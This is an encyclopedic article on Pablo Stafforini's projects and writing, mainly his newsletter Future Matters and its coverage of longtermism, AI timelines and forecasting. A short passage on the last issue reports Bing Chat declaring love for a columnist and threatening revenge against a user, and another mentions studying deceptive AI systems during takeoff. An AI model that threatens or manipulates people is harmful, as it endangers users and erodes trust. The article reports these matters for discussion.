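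They planned to add two to four articles a month and to publish new work in Spanish within a week of the English original. They also intended to open similar sites in other languages, including Arabic and French.

The podcast *La bisagra de la historia* is a side project of Tlön. Stafforini announced it in May 2024 with Pablo Melchor, president of the Spanish donation charity Ayuda Efectiva, and one other co-author. Its interviews with Spanish-speaking experts add new material in Spanish to Tlön's translations from English.

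Some of his smaller projects also make existing knowledge easier to find or remember. For the wiki, he built a public database of every work its articles cite, which contributors could use to insert references. The "Works" section of his website is a similar bibliography. He also helped turn a Forum post, "Some key numbers that (almost) every EA should know", into a deck of flashcards for Anki, a program that repeats each card at growing intervals until the user remembers it. He had once proposed making flashcards from the wiki too.

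## What he has written on longtermism, AI and the choice of causes

In March 2014 Stafforini published an interview with Paul Christiano about how to choose between causes. Stafforini began by asking what cause prioritization was and who was working on it. Christiano cared most about two kinds of research. One is comparing broad areas using what people already know about them, as the charity evaluator GiveWell had begun to do. The other is working out the long-term effects of things donors can change now, such as poverty or the pace of technology. Christiano thought the second was much harder and that few people had done it well.

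Stafforini then raised an argument Christiano had been making in talks, that donors should pay for research into the best opportunities before backing any of them. Christiano wouldn't have been surprised if the charity he thought best ten years later did several times as much good as his current choice. If it did three times as much, giving now would be better only if the good done now also tripled within the decade. That takes growth of about 12% a year, or more if the donor could have invested the money.

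Christiano doubted that most good deeds grow so fast. A cash gift to a poor family may earn a very high return at first, but the benefits spread to more people until they grow no faster than the world economy. He also saw no sign that serious problems were running out. He took more seriously the argument that donors should hurry because other well-informed donors might get to the best opportunities first. But he thought people easily overestimate how fast that group is growing. If it supplies 0.1% of all philanthropy and grows 20% a year faster than the rest, it will supply everything in about 40 years, so growth like that can't be normal.

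Stafforini added that all the effective altruists he could think of with long donation records had once supported causes they now considered significantly worse than their current favourites. He took this as evidence that research can uncover better options. The pattern is suggestive, but people who change their minds will think their choices have improved whether or not they have.

He also asked Christiano about Brian Tomasik's sceptical claim that charities differ in cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, which would leave less to gain from searching for the best ones. Christiano answered that the considerations behind this claim were compatible with quite large differences, and that published research can influence any donor who responds to evidence. Stafforini finished by asking what a convinced reader should do, and Christiano suggested funding the research or doing it. Stafforini's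 questions were about how to identify the best cause, and he never asked which one it was.

### A year of *Future Matters*

Van der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter, *Future Matters*, combined summaries of recent research, community news and a conversation with a researcher. They published nine issues, numbered 0 to 8, between 22 March 2022 and 21 March 2023. Many summaries end with a sentence or two of the editors' opinion, so the newsletter reveals more of Stafforini's views than the wiki does, although the two men give these opinions jointly.

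*Future Matters* covered AI from the start. The first item in its launch issue was a post by the philosopher Amanda Askell, who thought current AI systems were unlikely to be conscious but recommended caution, because wrongly denying a being moral status is much worse than wrongly granting it. AI's share of the coverage then grew. In April 2022, AI was the main subject of about 3 of the 16 pieces of research the editors discussed at length. By July it was the main subject of 7 of 12, and by February 2023 of 10 of 13.

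The rise in AI coverage wasn't steady. The September 2022 issue came out soon after MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and only about 4 of its 15 main items were on AI. According to the contents lists that van der Merwe and Stafforini published with the audio version, the others included climate change, volcanic eruptions and island refuges. Earlier guests included Ben Snodin, who talked about nanotechnology, and John Halstead, who talked about climate change, but the last four all talked about AI. The editors could only summarise what people were writing, and people were writing a lot about AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

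### Arguments about longtermism

In *#1*, van der Merwe and Stafforini discussed an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that "longtermism" was a worse brand than "existential risk", whatever its merits as philosophy. People are more likely to worry about advanced AI if told that it might kill them than if told about its effects on distant generations.

The editors thought this was a valid worry but doubted that it favoured "existential risk" as much as Alexander suggested. By definition, an existential risk threatens humanity's long-term potential, so both terms express the idea that most of what matters lies in the far future. "Existential risk" emphasises the threats, which are mostly near, while "longtermism" emphasises what is at stake. The editors are right about the definition, but Alexander was concerned with newcomers, few of whom know it. In a footnote, the editors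 partly concede the point by wondering whether Alexander just meant extinction.

The last issue included two proposals closer to Alexander's approach. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued that longtermists should use ordinary cost-benefit arguments to get governments to adopt policies against catastrophes, without stressing the overwhelming importance of the far future. Victoria Krakovna pointed out that people needn't be longtermists to care about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

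The Forum version of issue 1 also included a conversation with Petra Kosonen about probability discounting, the practice of treating very small probabilities as zero. Discounting threatens longtermism because one person's chance of preventing a catastrophe is usually tiny. Suppose a donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, and 10<sup>16</sup> future lives are at stake. The donation's expected value is ten million lives, but a donor who ignores chances below one in a million would value it at nothing. Kosonen later argued in a paper that discounting doesn't undermine the case for longtermism. The editors listed the paper in March 2023 without saying whether they agreed.

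They said more about animals. They didn't think factory farming was particularly likely to last more than a few centuries, but they wanted longtermists to take seriously other futures that contain defenceless beings, including digital ones.

In December 2022, van der Merwe and Stafforini wrote that they had enjoyed Kelsey Piper's critical review of MacAskill's book, though they didn't necessarily share its objections. They thought Piper had found the main source of disagreement over it. Most longtermists working on AI safety fear that people will fail to give AI systems the goals they want. MacAskill thought people were more likely to succeed, and would then fix the narrow values of the 21st century in place for a very long time. The more likely someone thinks failure is, the more reason they have to work on alignment rather than on improving values.

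The same issue came out after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the largest supporters of longtermist causes. In April the editors had created a Metaculus question on whether the FTX Future Fund would give more to such causes in 2022 than Open Philanthropy, and in July they thought the grant figures suggested it would. In this issue they condemned the fraud and wrote that they were "shocked and saddened".

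### Yudkowsky and the record of forecasters

In the July 2022 issue of *Future Matters*, the editors summarised "AGI ruin", a long post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was one of the first people to warn about AI. Yudkowsky argued that humanity has to solve alignment on the first try and against a deadline, that the current way of building AI adds technical difficulties, and that no existing safety approach has any hope of working.

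Christiano, by then a well-known alignment researcher, agreed with much of this. He accepted that dangerous systems could arrive soon and without warning, and that many safety researchers were working on the wrong problems. But he thought Yudkowsky had slid from doubting that the problem could be solved easily to doubting that it could be solved at all.

The dispute is partly about how suddenly AI will improve. As the editors had explained in April, Christiano expected gradual progress and Yudkowsky expected a sharp jump around human level. Buck Shlegeris argued that if progress is gradual, AI companies will meet small versions of the alignment problem early and have commercial reasons to fix them. John Wentworth replied that the companies will have stronger reasons to hide these problems than to fix them.

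Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should be wary of deferring to those estimates. He gave examples of forecasts by Yudkowsky that were wrong or overconfident, including near-term extinction from nanotechnology and the claim that Yudkowsky's own team would be able to build AGI before 2010. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He admitted to cherry-picking his examples, but hoped this was fair because Yudkowsky is so widely respected and often draws attention to his own successes.

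One commenter replied that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that researchers who never make bold claims have no failures to list. On this view, people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker doesn't necessarily assign reliable probabilities. Another commenter showed why the exact probability matters. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, compared with half of cases if the figure is 50%.

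The editors "broadly" agreed with Garfinkel's conclusions and suspected that a more systematic study would support them. They also found some of the objections plausible, especially those about his method. So they endorsed his conclusions more firmly than his evidence for them, even though nobody had done the systematic study.

Stafforini returned to the question in his own name more than three years later, in the comments on a late 2025 fundraising post by MIRI. Another user recalled Yudkowsky writing in a Facebook group, around 2015 or 2016, that deep learning was not "the royal road to AGI". Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, is the method behind today's leading systems. Stafforini asked for the post and wrote that, if Yudkowsky had said this, it would be "a relevant negative update" about his prediction record. On 18 January 2026 the other user found the old exchange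 and withdrew the recollection as unreliable.

A MIRI employee had argued in the same thread that Yudkowsky's guesses about methods never mattered to his main argument, which is that any sufficiently powerful AI will be very hard to make safe. Stafforini's comment is compatible with that, because he was judging Yudkowsky as a forecaster.

The July 2022 issue also touched on whether anyone can predict the distant future, which matters to longtermists because critics often say that nobody can. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had looked at a report on the predictions of three science-fiction writers. He found Isaac Asimov's record impressive, Arthur C. Clarke's solid and Robert Heinlein's poor, and concluded that past futurists had done fairly well, though three writers is a small sample. In December the editors added a review of about a dozen forecasters by Dan Luu, who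 found that the best understood the technology and learned from their mistakes, while the worst expected a single development to solve all of humanity's problems.

They also discussed Ollie Base's observation that mass extinctions and the collapse of empires usually take a long time. They agreed with critics that these are poor models for engineered pandemics or AI, but still considered the comparisons "an important input". This fits Stafforini's habit of starting a forecast from a rough prior.

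### How fast, and what markets expect

In *#7*, van der Merwe and Stafforini called Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff "impressive and significant". Davidson defined takeoff as the time between when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it can automate all of them. He built on a model by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI and when someone could afford it. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of AI research, which speeds up progress and lets AI take over more of that research. His median estimate for takeoff was about three years.

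When the editors interviewed him for the last issue, Davidson admitted that 20% was "pretty arbitrary". He wanted a starting point at which AI was already having a massive effect on the economy but the most dangerous period had not yet begun. Researchers would have years to study deceptive AI systems in the lab during a slow takeoff, but perhaps only months during a fast one.

Issue 7 covered both Davidson's model and an argument for longer timelines by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish. They reasoned that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would already be much higher, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer or dead. In the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly *r* = *ρ* + *θg*. Here *g* is expected growth in consumption, *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and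 *ρ* is how heavily they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it.

With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 30% would raise it to 31%, and a 10% yearly risk of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to about 13%. Rates in early 2023 showed no such rise, so either AGI was further away than many in effective altruism assumed or markets were badly wrong. The editors did not say which. The Situational Awareness fund, which Stafforini wrote about in 2026, is in effect a bet that markets are wrong.

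They found the qualitative parts of Jason Crawford's case that technological progress has slowed since the 1970s "hand-wavy", and thought the economic data were mostly inconclusive. They considered a literature review from Epoch, the organisation Stafforini later joined, the best existing summary of what was known about AI timelines.

Issue 7 also included an updated forecast from Samotsvety, whose forecasters gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041, up from about 32% by 2042. Misha Yagudin, Jonathan Mann and Nuño Sempere published the update. Stafforini is a member of Samotsvety, but the editors didn't name him as one of the forecasters, so the figures can't be attributed to him on that basis.

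By December 2026 AI systems had proved famous mathematical conjectures, but they still couldn't do most intellectual work as well as people. The outcome given a 10% chance therefore probably hasn't happened, as expected, but progress has been so quick that 2041 now looks late for a 50% chance.

The editors also summarised, without comment, Eli Dourado's argument that AI might fail to transform the economy, even if it transformed other parts of life, because regulation, lawsuits and public opposition hold back large sectors such as housing and health care.

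### The last issue

Most of the featured research in *Future Matters #8* (2023) concerned Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that had produced messages declaring love for a *New York Times* columnist and threatening revenge against another user. The editors summarised Karnofsky's view that this was no evidence of dangerous goals, because the chatbot was acting out stories and characters from its training text. He thought most paths to catastrophe require both a dangerous AI system and a company that releases it anyway. In his view, Bing Chat revealed little about the first condition, but it did show that companies were racing to release models they barely understood.

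The editors also covered the leading AI companies' thinking on safety. Anthropic didn't know whether aligning very powerful systems would be easy, extremely hard or effectively impossible, and was pursuing several lines of research meant to be useful in any of these cases. If alignment proved impossible, the company wanted to find out early enough to slow down. OpenAI had published a more general statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the editors wrote that they enjoyed Scott Alexander's critical commentary on it.

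One of the shorter items reported Joel Tan's estimate that lobbying to limit nuclear arsenals was about 5,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The editors did not comment on the estimate, though Tan called his report "shallow", meaning a quick first look, and such estimates depend heavily on guesses about how much lobbying changes policy.

They announced in the same issue that they were pausing the newsletter. The only reason they gave was that, after a year, they wanted to reflect on where to take it. They promised a separate post sharing their thoughts and inviting readers' input, but no such post appears in Stafforini's list, and there was no issue 9.

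### In his own name

Stafforini seems to have published no probability of an AI catastrophe, no date for AGI and no ranking of causes. He posted "AGI Predictions" on the EA Forum on 21 November 2020, but he often posts other people's work, and the title alone doesn't show that any of the predictions are his.

His most substantial argument about AI in his own name is in an undated quick take, a short informal post on the Forum. Pablo suggested that protests at leading AI companies may be much more effective than most protests, even leaving aside the arguments for AI safety itself. Only a handful of people attend the early ones, and he thought a protest's impact probably grows more slowly than its size. If impact grows with the square root of attendance, for example, each of five protesters has about 45 times the impact of each of 10,000. He added that very early protests are unprecedented,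 so they attract more attention for their size and can shape later ones. A small protest can therefore have a large effect per person, but that effect could be harmful. For example, it could alienate the companies' employees, a worry raised in the same thread.

Two other comments, both on his profile by June 2026, show his interests more than his opinions. In one, he asked some researchers to say more about their suggestion that confining an AI system might be "a bit of a dick move" towards it. In the other, he suggested that one reason effective altruists don't compete harder for public attention may be that they accept the "fidelity model", which recommends spreading ideas through channels that preserve nuance.

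His linkposts cover both sides of several debates. In September 2019 he shared Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness", which challenges attempts to rank causes. Mogensen argues that the indirect effects of our actions matter enormously and are almost impossible to foresee, so we may have no good grounds for preferring one charity to another. In July 2021 Stafforini shared a related paper by Mogensen and MacAskill. They argue that almost anything we do will harm someone in the distant future, so a strict rule against causing harm seems to require us to do as little as possible.

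He shared at least as much work by the defenders. He posted Dylan Matthews's case for caring about the year 3000 in December 2019 and, in March 2020, an interview in which Phil Trammell argued for investing money now to do more good later, much as Christiano had in 2014. He shared Richard Yetter Chappell's "Beneficentrism", which argues that helping others should be central to anyone's moral life, a month before he shared Michael Nielsen's critical notes on effective altruism in June 2022. The first item in the newsletter's May 2022 issue was Stefan Schubert's "Against cluelessness".
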